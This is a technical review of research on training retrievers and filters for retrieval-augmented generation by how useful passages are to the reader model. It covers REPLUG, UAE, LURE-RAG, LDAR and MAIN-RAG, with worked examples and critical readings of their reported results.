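*Beyond Relevance* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) traces the distinction between relevance and usefulness to a 1971 paper by William Cooper. Search engines could only estimate usefulness indirectly, for instance from clicks. When the reader is a language model, a developer can measure usefulness by supplying a passage and checking how it affects the answer.

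Shi, Min and colleagues (2023), in *REPLUG*, used this to train a retriever while leaving the reader unchanged. The reader processes the question with each retrieved passage separately, and the system records how probable the known correct answer becomes. Normalising these values gives a distribution U over the passages, with the largest share for the most helpful one. Normalising the retriever's own scores gives a second distribution, R. Training then adjusts the retriever to reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far R is from U:

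KL(U‖R) = Σ_d U(d) · log( U(d) / R(d) )

The method needs the reader's probabilities but not its parameters, so it works with models available only as a service. With the tuned retriever, GPT-3 improved by 6.3% at predicting text and Codex by 5.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Both gains are relative to the language model without retrieval, so they include the benefit of adding retrieval as well as that of tuning the retriever.

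### Distilling a reader's utility into a dense retriever

In *Aligning Dense Retrievers with LLM Utility via Distillation*, Sandhu, Mu and colleagues (2026) add a second model between the reader and the retriever. They call the result Utility-Aligned Embeddings (UAE).

**Computing utility.** The reader, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, receives a question q and one passage d. The utility is the average probability it gives to each token of the correct answer a, using a geometric mean:

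U(q, d, a) = exp( (1/|a|) Σ_t log p(x_t | x_<t, q, d) )

If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the utility is √0.36, or 0.6. For questions with several acceptable answers, the method averages over them. In principle, this score can show whether a passage distracts the reader as well as whether it helps. Suppose the right answer has a utility of 0.5 from the reader's stored knowledge alone. A passage that the reader ignores would leave the score near 0.5, while the *Smokey* passage might lower it to 0.1.

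**Training the reward model.** Raw utilities are noisy. They depend on the answer's length and exact wording, and even on small numerical differences between runs. The researchers therefore train a reward model R, a small encoder that reads the question and passage together and outputs one number. For any two passages where d_i has higher utility than d_j, the loss is

max(0, δ − (R(q, d_i) − R(q, d_j)))

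The loss reaches zero once the better passage leads by the margin δ, so the reward model learns the order of passages without reproducing their exact utilities. On NewsQA, a news question set, the model scored 0.86 on nDCG@1, which checks the top-ranked passage, while the standard retrievers and reranker scored at most 0.72. It put 70% of passage pairs in the right order, so the retriever still learns from many wrong comparisons.

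**Matching the retriever to the rewards.** The reward model is too slow to search a collection, so its scores become a target for the retriever. Over a set of candidate passages, the target distribution π* and the retriever's distribution π are

π*(d) ∝ exp(λ · R(q, d)) and π(d) ∝ exp(f(q) · f(d) / τ)

where f is the encoder, and λ and τ control how sharply each distribution favours its top passages. Training minimises −Σ π*(d) log π(d). If the target gave the gold passage a share of 1, this would be the contrastive loss. Here the target is graded. Suppose the three passages in the earlier example have rewards of 2, 1 and −1, with λ = 1. Their target shares are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, while the retriever currently gives them 0.62, 0.38 and 0.002. Training lowers the second passage's share towards 0.26, whereas contrastive training would push it towards zero.

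A passage is used as a negative only if it ranks high in similarity and its reward is well below that of the gold passage. This keeps many false negatives out of training while retaining similar passages that do not help the reader.

After training, the system can search without the reader or the reward model. The table gives recall for the top-ranked passage, the F1 score of Llama-3's answers, and the search time. QASPER is a set of questions about scientific papers.

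| Method | QASPER recall | QASPER answer F1 | NewsQA recall | NewsQA answer F1 | Time on QASPER (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-Base, the starting retriever | 36.9 | 23.9 | 34.2 | 38.6 | 8 |
| UAE | 48.2 | 27.0 | 54.9 | 45.6 | 9 |
| NV-Embed V2 | 47.0 | 27.8 | 47.4 | 43.4 | 52 |
| ColBERTv2 | 40.8 | 26.7 | 55.1 | 47.3 | 46 |
| SePer, a reranker that runs a language model | 59.8 | 32.6 | 60.6 | 47.6 | 1,696 |
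| UAE followed by SePer | 61.9 | 34.0 | 66.4 | 50.5 | 1,704 |

UAE clearly improves on its starting point with almost no loss of speed, and it works well as a first stage before a slow reranker. Its lead over other retrievers is less clear, because NV-Embed V2 gives better answers on QASPER and ColBERTv2 does on NewsQA, though both are slower. The abstract reports a 17.3% gain in answer F1 on QASPER, but a rise from 23.9 to 27.0 is about 13%.

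The recall figures also overstate how well the method works. Each search covers a pool of only 50 passages, which the researchers built partly with the reward model, and a passage counts as relevant if its utility passes a threshold. UAE is therefore tested on much the same signal it learned from, so answer F1 is a more independent check.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from utility. The natural comparison is BGE-Base with ordinary contrastive training on the same questions. The paper includes a contrastively tuned retriever, but its recall on QASPER is 6.2, far below the 36.9 of BGE-Base without tuning. That training run evidently went wrong, so we can't use it to judge how well a properly tuned conventional retriever would do. After training on QASPER, the utility-tuned model matched or improved on its starting point on four other datasets, which suggests that what it learned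 is not specific to QASPER.

### LURE-RAG: a reranker without a neural network

Chandra, Ganguly and Ounis (2026), in *LURE-RAG*, train a very small reranker and leave the retriever unchanged. For each training question, they give a reader, Phi-3-mini, one retrieved passage at a time. They measure each passage's utility by scoring the reader's answer against the reference answer.

The reranker represents each question-passage pair with 14 numbers, such as the lengths of the question and passage, the rarity of their words, how many words they share and the original retrieval score. It combines these using LambdaMART, a method that builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. When two passages are in the wrong order, the correction is larger if swapping them would change nDCG more, so mistakes near the top count most. REPLUG's objective has no such weighting.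 The reranker reorders ten passages, and the top five go to the reader.

On Natural Questions with BM25 retrieval, the reader Qwen2.5-14B answered 35.5% of questions correctly with the original order, 37.1% with LURE-RAG, 37.8% with a neural reranker trained on REPLUG's objective, and 38.2% with UR-RAG, a neural version of LURE-RAG. The corresponding figures for Llama-3.2-1B were 28.8%, 28.9%, 29.3% and 30.0%.

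Chandra and colleagues report that LURE-RAG reaches 97–98% of the REPLUG-style reranker's performance, but BM25's original order already reaches 94% with Qwen and 98% with Llama. LURE-RAG achieves 72% of that reranker's improvement over BM25 with Qwen and 27% with Llama. The experiments also lack a reranker trained on ordinary relevance labels, so some of the gain may come from reranking in general.

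LURE-RAG is probably a weak defence against distractors. The BM25 score is by far its most influential feature, and none of its 14 features represents what a passage asserts. A passage that names the right film and one that names the wrong film can have nearly the same length, rare words and overlap with the question. The neural version at least processes the text itself.

### Utility labels written by a language model

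REPLUG, UAE and LURE-RAG all need a correct answer for every training question. *Leveraging LLMs for Utility-Focused Annotation* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this requirement by using a language model, Qwen2.5-32B, to judge which passages are useful. For each of about 491,000 MS MARCO questions, the model selects the relevant passages from a pool of candidates. It then writes an answer from them and selects the passages that were useful for writing it. On average, it keeps 6.2 passages per question as relevant and 2.9 as useful.

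Some of those 2.9 will be wrong, so the choice of loss matters. One option adds up a separate contrastive loss for every positive, which requires each of them to score highly. The researchers instead put the sum of all the positives inside one logarithm:

loss = −log[ Σ_{p⁺} exp(s(q, p⁺)) / Σ_p exp(s(q, p)) ]

If a good positive scores 0.80, a doubtful one 0.30 and a negative 0.50, with t = 0.1 as before, the separate losses add up to 5.1. Nearly all of that comes from the doubtful passage, so training would mainly push that passage's score up. The combined loss is only 0.05 because the good passage alone already far outweighs the negative. In the experiments, the combined loss gave a mean reciprocal rank of 35.3 on MS MARCO, against 34.0 for separate losses.

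Human labels were still better on data like the training data, but model-written labels were better on other data. The last column below gives exact match for Llama-3.1-8B with the top five passages.

| Training labels | MS MARCO, reciprocal rank | 14 other collections, nDCG@10 | Natural Questions, answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human relevance labels | 38.6 | 43.1 | 42.8 |
| REPLUG-style answer probabilities | 33.8 | 38.4 | 41.1 |
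| Utility selected by a language model | 35.3 | 45.3 | 44.4 |

Training on the model's labels and then on 20% of the human labels raised the MS MARCO score to 38.2, and using all the human labels raised it to 39.3. The researchers put the computing cost of the model's labels at $339 and estimate that human labels for every candidate would cost about $1.37 million. The estimate for human labels assumes paying annotators to judge 31 passages per question, far more than MS MARCO's annotators judged.

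REPLUG's objective does badly here, although it beat BM25 in the LURE-RAG experiments. The task there was easier, because a reranker only has to reorder ten passages that BM25 has already found, while a retriever has to rank millions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on answer probabilities fits the retriever too closely to its training task, which would explain why its performance drops more on other collections.

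The same approach can train a model to choose passages as well as rank them. Zhang and colleagues trained one 1.7-billion-parameter model on relevance rankings and another on utility selections, both produced by Qwen3-32B for 100,000 questions. With Llama-3.1-8B as the reader and BGE as the retriever, the utility selector reached 41.6% exact match on HotpotQA, while the relevance ranker reached 38.4% at its best cut-off. On the simpler Natural Questions, the difference was not statistically significant. *Rethinking the Reranker* (2026) describes a selector trained by reinforcement learning on the reader's results. Its training omits questions that the reader nearly always or never gets right, because the choice of passages would not change the reward.

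### Whether utility transfers between readers

A retriever trained for one reader may have to serve another after an upgrade. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested whether the same passages help different readers. They define the utility of passage d for reader L as

u(d; L, q) = Acc(L(q, d)) − Acc(L(q, ∅))

where ∅ means no passage. A passage is useful if it turns a wrong answer into a right one. The researchers found the useful passages for four readers among the top 20 search results, then gave each reader the passages that had helped the others. The columns below are in order of how much each source model knew, with its accuracy on Natural Questions without passages in brackets.

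| Reader | Useful to Qwen3-8B (24.7%) | Useful to Qwen3-14B (30.4%) | Useful to Qwen3-32B (34.5%) | Useful to Llama-3.1-8B (36.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 74.6 | 60.6 | 58.1 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 66.8 | 76.8 | 65.2 | 60.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.9 | 65.5 | 64.4 | 76.2 |

Each reader does best with the passages found useful for it, by about 10 points or more. Qwen3-8B does worse with the passages found useful for Llama (55.0%) than with all 20 search results (58.4%). The researchers conclude that a passage's usefulness depends on the model reading it.

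Part of the gap probably comes from how useful passages are defined. If a reader can already answer a question, no passage can improve its accuracy, so its set of useful passages is empty and can't help a reader that doesn't know the answer. The table fits this explanation closely, because the scores fall from left to right in every row, excluding each reader's score on its own passages. The sets that transfer worst therefore come from the models that knew the most. A cleaner test would use only questions that none of the readers can answer without passages. The scores for a reader's own passages are also upper bounds, because the researchers chose those passages by checking which ones led to the correct answer.

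Passages that a model judges useful without seeing the correct answer transfer much better to other models. On Natural Questions, Llama answered 59.0% to 60.2% of questions correctly, whichever of the four models had selected the passages. On 2WikiQA, whose questions often require combining facts, it scored 36.4% with its own selections and 41.3% with those of Qwen3-32B, so having a stronger model select the passages mattered more than having the same model select and answer. Chandra and colleagues likewise found that a reranker trained on Phi-3's utilities helped Llama and Qwen.

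This suggests that developers can reuse a utility-trained retriever with a new reader, though perhaps not with the best results. It also fits the finding that readers largely agree on which passages are distracting. A plausible wrong answer can mislead readers with quite different knowledge, but whether a passage fills a gap depends on what the reader already knows.

### Higher accuracy and the loss from distractors

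None of the studies that train a retriever, reranker or selector on utility measures the loss from distractors before and after training. Sandhu and colleagues and the work on utility annotation report retrieval scores and answer quality. Chandra and colleagues report answer accuracy and F1, and the study of small selectors reports answer scores and how well the selected passages match the gold ones. The REPLUG results are for overall performance. Thakur and colleagues test ranking without a reader. Sandhu and colleagues write that UAE "significantly reduces semantic distractors", but they infer this from better retrieval and never add distractors to a fixed gold passage.

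As the previous section described, Amiraz and colleagues measure the loss directly, but for readers, not for a newly trained retriever. The study of LLM-specific utility also contains the figures needed to calculate a loss. In it, Zhang and colleagues gave each reader the human-labelled gold passages alone, then the same passages with the top 20 search results added.

| Reader | Natural Questions, gold only | With search results | Loss | MS MARCO, gold only | With search results | Loss |
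|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5 | 61.2 | 9.3 | 60.3 | 41.4 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.3 | 59.9 | 7.4 | 64.9 | 43.8 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.6 | 63.6 | 7.9 | 70.4 | 46.5 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.6 | 67.4 | 6.2 | 70.7 | 49.3 | 21.4 |

On TriviaQA, by contrast, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of 1.1. These are net effects, since some of the added passages also contain the answer. They show how much an ordinary retriever's results can lower accuracy even when the reader has good evidence. On MS MARCO, the largest reader loses almost as much accuracy as the smaller ones.

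The same design could test a utility-trained retriever. A researcher would keep the gold passages fixed and add the highest-ranked irrelevant passages from the old retriever in one run and from the new retriever in another. If the new retriever's passages lower the reader's accuracy less, its training has reduced distraction. If they lower it just as much, the new retriever's higher accuracy comes from finding gold passages more often, and users will still get misleading answers when it fails to find one.

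## Learning how many passages to pass on

However good the retriever, a developer still has to decide how many of its passages to give the reader. Passing on more makes it likelier that the reader gets the gold passage, and likelier that it gets distractors too. Let C(k) be the probability that the top k passages include the gold one (coverage), and a(k) the reader's accuracy when they do. Leaving aside answers from stored knowledge,

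accuracy(k) ≈ C(k) · a(k)

Coverage, C(k), can only rise with k, while a(k) usually falls. Suppose, for illustration, that C(k) is 0.50, 0.75, 0.90 and 0.97 for 1, 5, 20 and 100 passages, and a(k) is 0.86, 0.80, 0.72 and 0.60. Accuracy is the product of the two, or 43%, 60%, 65% and 58%, so it is highest at 20 passages of these four settings.

*Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) tested four readers on Natural Questions. With e5, a strong dense retriever, accuracy rose and then fell, or at least levelled off, as the readers received more passages. With BM25, which has lower coverage, accuracy mostly kept rising or dipped slightly. One reason is that e5's mistakes, like ADORE's, are more misleading than BM25's, and they lowered accuracy more when added to a fixed gold passage.

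Kinderman, Hoffer and colleagues (2026), in *UNREAL*, found that retrieved distractors also hurt a newer model, Nemotron-3-Nano, more than random ones did, and that the gap widened as the number of distractors grew. They tested the model on NoLiMa, in which the question shares no keywords with the passage that answers it.

Adding passages does not always reduce accuracy, though. In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026), going from 5 to 50 passages on open-ended medical questions changed each of five models' word-overlap scores by at most 0.13 points. In *APEX-Searcher* (2026), the small reader Qwen2.5-3B improved with up to three documents, then levelled off or got worse. The best number evidently depends on the reader, the retriever and the question, so any fixed number will be wrong for many questions.

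### How LDAR chooses a band of passages

LDAR (Learning Distraction-Aware Retrieval) learns the number from whether the reader answers correctly. Shim, Kim and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026. They call it an adaptive retriever, but the retriever and the reader both stay frozen. Training changes only a small network between them, which works as follows:

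1. The frozen retriever computes the similarity between the question and each of N passages. These N scores are the network's only input.
2. A two-layer Transformer processes all the scores together, so its output can depend on the shape of the whole list.
3. The network outputs the parameters of two Beta distributions, which are probability distributions over the numbers from 0 to 1. It draws a lower quantile q_L from one and an upper quantile q_U from the other. (In the implementation, the second draw sets the width of the band, which keeps the upper end above the lower one.)
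4. With the passages sorted from least to most similar, the system passes on those from position ⌊N·q_L⌋ to position ⌊N·q_U⌋, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. It always passes on at least one.
5. The reader answers, and GPT-4o compares the answer with the reference. The reward r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Training maximises the expected reward J over questions and draws, by adjusting the network's parameters θ:

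J(θ) = E[r]

θ ← θ + γ · r · ∇_θ log π_θ(q_L, q_U | s)

Here, s is the list of scores, π_θ is the probability of drawing that band, and γ is the step size. The update makes a band more probable after it leads to a correct answer. It needs only the reward, so it works with readers available only as a paid service. As written, the update changes nothing after a wrong answer. However, the paper's settings include a moving-average baseline, which suggests that training subtracts the recent average reward from r, so that wrong answers make a band less probable.

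Suppose the film question has ten passages, numbered from 1 (least similar) to 10 (most similar). Passage 10 is the *Smokey* passage, 9 is the gold passage, and 8 is about Nelson's songs in other films. The network first draws q_L = 0.92 and q_U = 1, which selects passages 9 and 10. Falcon answers "Smokey and the Bandit II", as it did when Amiraz and colleagues gave it those two passages, and the reward is 0. On a later pass, the network draws 0.82 and 0.95, which selects passages 8 and 9. Falcon answers correctly, and the reward is 1.

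If q_L came from a Beta distribution with α = 4 and β = 2, its mean was 0.667. The gradient of the log-probability of drawing 0.82 is 0.25 for α and −0.43 for β. If training changed α and β directly, with a step of 0.1, they would become 4.025 and 1.957, and the mean would rise to 0.673, slightly closer to the successful draw. Training changes the network's weights instead, so the bands for other questions with similar scores also move.

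### Why a band trains better than separate choices

Shim and colleagues tried a more flexible network that decides on each passage separately. It learned to pass on nearly every passage, and its accuracy was lower than the band version's. They attribute the failure to the number of possible selections. Ten passages allow 1,023 non-empty sets but only 55 bands, and 256 passages allow about 10⁷⁷ sets but only 32,896 bands.

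A single reward also gives little information about which of 256 decisions helped. Training probably gets stuck easily at passing on every passage, because this guarantees coverage and dropping any one passage seldom changes the answer. Adding a penalty for the amount of text made training collapse the other way, with too few passages passed on and lower accuracy.

The drawback of bands is that they can't have gaps. If a question needs passages 8 and 10 and passage 9 is a distractor, the reader must either receive all three or miss some of the evidence.

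### Results on long documents

The main tests use LaRA, a benchmark of questions about novels, financial statements and academic papers. In its longest setting, each question comes with one document of up to 128,000 tokens, cut into about 256 overlapping passages. LDAR therefore has far fewer passages to search than it would in a collection of millions. The document contains the answer in three of the four tasks: finding a fact, reasoning from the text, and comparing parts of it. In the fourth, the document lacks the answer and the reader should decline to answer.

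The table averages results across five open readers, whose parameters are public, and four closed ones from OpenAI and Google. BGM is a trained model that reads the top five passages and picks a subset.

| Passages given to the reader | Open, all tasks | Open, answerable | Open, should decline | Closed, all tasks | Closed, answerable | Closed, should decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 51.47 | 43.9 | 74.1 | 57.50 | 52.8 | 71.6 |
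| Top 5, reranked | 54.67 | 49.3 | 70.9 | 64.42 | 61.2 | 74.1 |
| BGM | 57.20 | 51.9 | 73.1 | 61.65 | 57.7 | 73.4 |
| Top 50 | 53.77 | 51.3 | 61.2 | 64.92 | 69.0 | 52.7 |
| Full document | 43.65 | 41.7 | 49.5 | 69.97 | 73.8 | 58.4 |
| LDAR | 61.55 | 60.6 | 64.3 | 76.22 | 79.7 | 65.9 |

LDAR has the best overall average for both open and closed readers. With open readers, it beats BGM by 4.35 points across all four tasks and by nearly 9 across the three answerable ones. It passes on about 25% of the text to open readers and 52% to closed ones, which cope better with long inputs. It is also faster than reranking. On the fact-finding task with open readers, LDAR took 3.9 seconds per question, compared with 18.4 with a reranker and 15.4 with the full document.

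The amount of text passed on does not fully explain LDAR's gain. Passing on the top 50 passages gives the reader about 26% of the document, nearly the same share that LDAR gives open readers, but scores almost 8 points lower. Part of that difference could come from training LDAR separately for each reader and task, since a developer could also tune a fixed number of passages that way. For Llama-3.1-8B, choosing the best fixed number tested for each answerable task in hindsight gave scores of 69.3, 55.8 and 34.1. LDAR scored 77.6, 59.6 and 41.5, so adapting to the individual question seems to help too.

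These test sets are small. Individual readers' scores on the comparison task differ by multiples of about 2.4 points, which implies 41 questions, so LDAR's 7.4-point lead there amounts to three questions. LDAR had the best average for eight of the nine readers, which makes luck a less likely explanation, although all nine answered the same questions. The exception was Mistral-Nemo, for which LDAR averaged 50.9 and BGM averaged 51.1.

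The researchers also applied the trained networks to two other datasets without further training. They used the network from the comparison task for HotpotQA and the one from the fact-finding task for Natural Questions. They added distractors to both datasets to make inputs of about 128,000 tokens.

| Passages given to the reader | HotpotQA, open | HotpotQA, closed | Natural Questions, open | Natural Questions, closed |
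|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full input | 44.2 | 78.0 | 37.4 | 59.0 |
| Top 5, reranked | 55.8 | 60.5 | 41.0 | 45.0 |
| LDAR | 60.0 | 81.8 | 49.2 | 61.0 |

The gains over the better alternative range from 2 to 8 points and depend on using each network on the kind of task it was trained for. When the researchers swapped the two networks, the one trained on fact-finding passed on too few passages for HotpotQA, the other passed on too many for Natural Questions, and accuracy dropped in both cases.

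### Questions that the reader should decline

LaRA's fourth task counts only declining to answer as correct, though some applications would prefer an answer from stored knowledge. LDAR does better on this task than giving the reader the full document, but it scores below five reranked passages by 6.6 points with open readers and 8.2 with closed ones. Giving the reader only the top passage works best, at 84.9% with open readers and 83.7% with closed ones. Each additional on-topic passage gives the reader another chance to find something that looks like an answer. But the top passage alone scores only about 31% on the fact-finding task, so a system tuned for declining would do poorly at answering.

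LDAR's scores on the declining task come from the network trained on fact-finding. When Shim and colleagues trained the network on the declining task, with Llama-3.1-8B as the reader, it quickly learned to pass on almost nothing. They also describe passing on irrelevant text as a way to trigger refusals. Both strategies earn the full reward, because declining is the correct response to every training question and leaving out evidence never lowers the reward. They therefore used the task only for evaluation.

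Mixing answerable and unanswerable questions in training would remove this shortcut. The network would then have to infer from the scores alone whether the document contains an answer. That may often be impossible, since an on-topic passage without the answer can score as highly as one that contains it.

### Recognising distractors or limiting exposure

The network receives the passages' scores but not their text, so it can't identify a distractor. If the *Smokey* passage and the gold passage swapped scores, the network would receive the same ten numbers and draw from the same distributions, but the band that worked in the example would leave out the gold passage.

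The network can learn which bands tend to work for a given reader when the scores have a certain shape. LDAR usually picks a narrow band at the top when a few scores stand out, and a wider one when the scores are low and flat. With Qwen-2.5-7B on the fact-finding task, it sometimes skipped the highest-ranked passages, mostly in the lists with the lowest scores overall. The researchers tested this by moving a fixed-size window along the ranking, and found that the top passage could hurt accuracy in such lists. With Gemini-2.5-pro, LDAR did not skip the top of the ranking in any of the 100 lists examined. It had learned that high-ranked passages are riskier for some readers than for others, but it had no way to identify which particular passage is misleading.

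The comparison with the full document gives the best evidence that limiting exposure helps. The full document contains all the available evidence, so LDAR can't improve on its coverage. LDAR's lead of about 18 points with open readers must therefore come from removing text, either because some of it was distracting or because the readers handle very long inputs badly. Its lead over five reranked passages probably comes mainly from better coverage, since LDAR passes on far more text. The paper's tables give accuracy and the share of text used, but not how many gold passages and distractors each band contained, so they don't show exactly how much each effect contributes.

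Because LDAR depends on one retriever's scores, changing the retriever can undo the benefit. On the comparison task, Llama-3.1-8B scored 39.0% with LDAR trained on scores from gte-large, but 26.8% with LDAR trained on scores from bge-large and then switched to gte-large. It scored 34.1% when given the full document.

A system can also choose a cut-off from the scores without any training. *Tail-Aware Adaptive-k* (Song, Fang and colleagues, 2026) finds the bend in the curve of ranked scores, then tests nearby cut-offs and chooses the one after which the remaining scores best fit a statistical model of noise. The method keeps about 94% of the relevant passages, but roughly half of what it passes on is irrelevant. Across three datasets, readers using it averaged 61.6% accuracy, against 60.4% when GPT-4o chose the number of passages and 57.8% with a simpler rule that cuts at the largest gap between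 scores. On MuSiQue, however, whose questions require two to four facts, GPT-4o's choices did better, at 48.6% against 46.7%. Song and colleagues did not compare the method with LDAR. It gives every reader the same passages, whereas LDAR can give fewer to a reader that is easily misled.

### Predicting the number from the question

*Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Iratni, Boughanem and Dkaki, 2025) describes a system that predicts how many passages to pass on from the wording of the question. For example, "When was the director of *Honeysuckle Rose* born?" needs two facts, the director's name and a birth date, which usually come from two passages. The researchers trained RoBERTa, a small language encoder, to classify questions as needing two, three or four steps, and the system passes on one passage per step.

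They had reason to avoid extra passages, because adding a single distractor to the gold passages lowered the performance of an older reader, Flan-T5-XL, by more than 26% on two-step questions and by about 14% on longer ones. But the classifier alone did not reliably help. The table shows exact match with their best reranker, BGE.

| Selection | MuSiQue | MultihopRAG | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
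| Always five passages | 17.7 | 60.1 | 48.8 |
| Number from the classifier | 16.2 | 61.9 | 48.6 |
| Number from the classifier, passages picked by a language model | 19.9 | 62.5 | 52.9 |

Passing on exactly as many passages as a question needs leaves no room for ranking mistakes, and this is a bigger problem than misclassifying how many it needs. If the two gold passages for a two-step question rank first and fourth, the reader model gets only one of them, plus a distractor. On MuSiQue with a plain dense retriever, always using the correct number of passages gave 12.8%, while always using five gave 14.1%.

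The method therefore needs a reranker that puts all the gold passages at the top. In the best version, Mistral Nemo, a language model with 12 billion parameters, reads five passages and picks as many as the classifier specifies. When Mistral Nemo also had to choose the number, the MuSiQue score fell to 17.1%, so the classifier helped. A simulated perfect reranker working from the same five passages reached 21.6%.

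Iratni and colleagues also simulated a retriever that always ranks the gold passages first. With this retriever, always passing on five passages gave 48.1%, passing on the number chosen by the classifier gave 53.5%, and passing on the correct number gave 56.4%. Always passing on four gave 52.3%, so a better fixed number achieved most of the classifier's advantage over five passages. They did not test the language-model picker with a fixed three or four passages, so it is unclear how much the real system gains from adapting the number to each question.

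The classifier uses the question but no information about how the search went. LDAR uses the search scores instead of the question. Neither can remove a misleading passage from the middle of a ranking. Iratni and colleagues' full system can, because a language model reads the passages before the reader does, but this requires an extra model call for every question.

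## MAIN-RAG: filtering passages without training

MAIN-RAG, a training-free filter from Chang and colleagues, differs from LDAR and the question classifier in having a language model read every passage before choosing which to pass on. Its name refers to "multi-agent filtering". The agents are three sets of instructions, and a single model followed all three in each main experiment.

### How the filter works

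The retriever returns up to twenty passages for a question. The system then takes four steps:

1. A predictor answers the question from each passage separately.
2. A judge receives the question, one passage and the predictor's answer. It should say "Yes" only if the passage gives specific information for answering the question and the answer is based on that passage. Otherwise it should say "No".
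3. The system turns the judge's response into a score and drops the passages with low scores.
4. A final predictor, which is the system's reader, answers from the remaining passages, with the highest-scoring one first.

The score compares the probabilities that the judge gives to the two words:

s = log P(Yes) − log P(No)

A score of 0 means the judge is equally likely to answer "Yes" or "No", and a score of 2.5 means "Yes" is about 12 times as likely as "No". Unlike a plain verdict, the score can rank passages that would all get a "Yes". MAIN-RAG did better than a variant that used only the verdicts.

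If τ is the mean of a question's scores and σ is their standard deviation, the system keeps a passage when

s ≥ τ − n·σ

The default is n = 0, so a passage must score at least the mean. Larger values of n keep more passages.

Suppose the film question has three passages, with invented scores of 3.8 for the *Smokey* passage, 2.5 for the one about Nelson's songs in other films, and 4.2 for the gold passage. The mean is 3.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.73. With n = 0, the cut-off is the mean, so the filter keeps only the *Smokey* and gold passages. With n = 1.5, the cut-off drops to about 2.4 and the filter keeps all three.

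With n = 0, the reader therefore gets the same two passages that led Falcon to the wrong film. If the judge had scored the *Smokey* passage −3.0 for denying the connection, the mean would have been about 1.2. The filter would then have kept the other two passages, from which Falcon answered correctly.

The filter depends on the judge's accuracy, and the judge will probably make some mistakes. It is the same model as the reader, so a passage that misleads one may well mislead the other. It also sees one passage at a time, so it can't detect contradictions between passages. Judging passages separately is also a problem when a question needs facts from several of them. For "When was the director of *Honeysuckle Rose* born?", a passage that names the director but gives no birth date should get a "No" under the judge's instructions, even though the reader needs it.

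### When every passage is relevant, or none is

Chang and colleagues set the cut-off separately for each question because scores vary widely between questions. In three worked examples with Mistral-7B, the mean scores were 9.6, 0.5 and −8.4. The lowest mean was for a question about the capital of Gmina Czorsztyn, a district in Poland. One of the passages that the filter kept mentioned the right town, Maniowy, and the reader model gave it as the answer. A fixed cut-off of 0 would probably have removed most of the passages for that question.

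However, a cut-off at the mean ignores how good the passages are overall. Suppose one question's passages score 7, 8 and 9, and another's score −9, −8 and −7. The filter keeps the top two in both cases, although the judge rates every passage in the first list useful and every passage in the second useless. Adding the same number to all the scores never changes which passages the filter keeps, whatever the value of n.

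If every passage is relevant, the filter still drops those that score below the mean. This does little harm when the passages repeat one another, but it can remove a needed fact when they don't. If no passage is relevant, the filter still keeps at least one, because the highest score can't be below the mean. The reader then gets the irrelevant passages that scored highest. In another worked example, the question was about Arcangelo Ghisleri's occupation, and the reference answer was "journalist". The surviving passages included entries on an archangel, two painters and a composer, all named Arcangelo. The reader called Ghisleri a geographer, writer and politician.

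*Principled Context Engineering for RAG* (2025) instead calibrates one cut-off on questions whose relevant passages are already known. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets the cut-off so that a chosen share of the relevant text should remain. The filter can keep every passage when they all score well and none when they all score badly. But it needs labelled examples, which MAIN-RAG does not, and its guarantee holds only if new questions resemble the ones used for calibration.

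### Gains over plain RAG

The table compares MAIN-RAG with plain RAG, both using the same reader. TriviaQA has trivia questions, PopQA has questions about obscure people and things, and ARC-Challenge has multiple-choice science questions. ASQA has ambiguous questions, and its score measures how many of the acceptable answers appear in a longer response.

| Reader and test | No retrieval | Plain RAG | MAIN-RAG | Gain over plain RAG (points) | Relative gain |
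|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | 54.8 | 69.4 | 71.0 | 1.6 | 2.3% |
| Mistral-7B, PopQA | 26.2 | 55.5 | 58.9 | 3.4 | 6.1% |
| Mistral-7B, ARC-Challenge | 55.5 | 57.1 | 58.9 | 1.8 | 3.2% |
| Mistral-7B, ASQA | 11.2 | 32.4 | 35.7 | 3.3 | 10.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 68.4 | 73.1 | 74.1 | 1.0 | 1.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, PopQA | 29.2 | 61.8 | 64.0 | 2.2 | 3.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 58.8 | 55.6 | 61.9 | 6.3 | 11.3% |
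| Llama-3-8B, ASQA | 19.4 | 37.1 | 39.2 | 2.1 | 5.7% |

MAIN-RAG reports a 2–11% improvement in accuracy, which matches the relative gains. In percentage points, the gains range from 1.0 to 6.3, and most are between 1 and 3.5. The paper also reports a margin of up to 12.0% with Llama 3, which matches the relative rise in a fluency score on ASQA.

The largest gain was 6.3 points, with Llama 3 on ARC-Challenge. About half of that gain recovers accuracy lost to retrieval, which had lowered it from 58.8% to 55.6%, and the other half is an improvement over using no retrieval. For Mistral on PopQA, plain retrieval had already added 29 points, and the filter added another 3.4.

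All eight gains are positive, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but some of the gains are small. Mistral's 1.8-point gain on ARC-Challenge is about 21 questions out of 1,172. *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, points out that the results for MAIN-RAG and several similar systems come from single evaluation runs.

The results also don't measure robustness directly. The passages came from an ordinary retriever, Contriever, without a controlled amount of noise as in RGB. Without a score with only the gold passages, we can't calculate how much accuracy was lost to distraction or how much of that loss the filter removed.

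### Filtering or ordering

MAIN-RAG both removes passages and reorders the rest, and either could improve the answers. Chang and colleagues ran two experiments that help to separate these effects. In one, they reversed the order of the surviving passages, putting the lowest-scoring first. In the other, they relaxed the cut-off. With n = 1.5, the filter can remove at most six of twenty passages, because no more than six scores can be that far below the mean. If the scores follow a bell curve, it will remove only about one.

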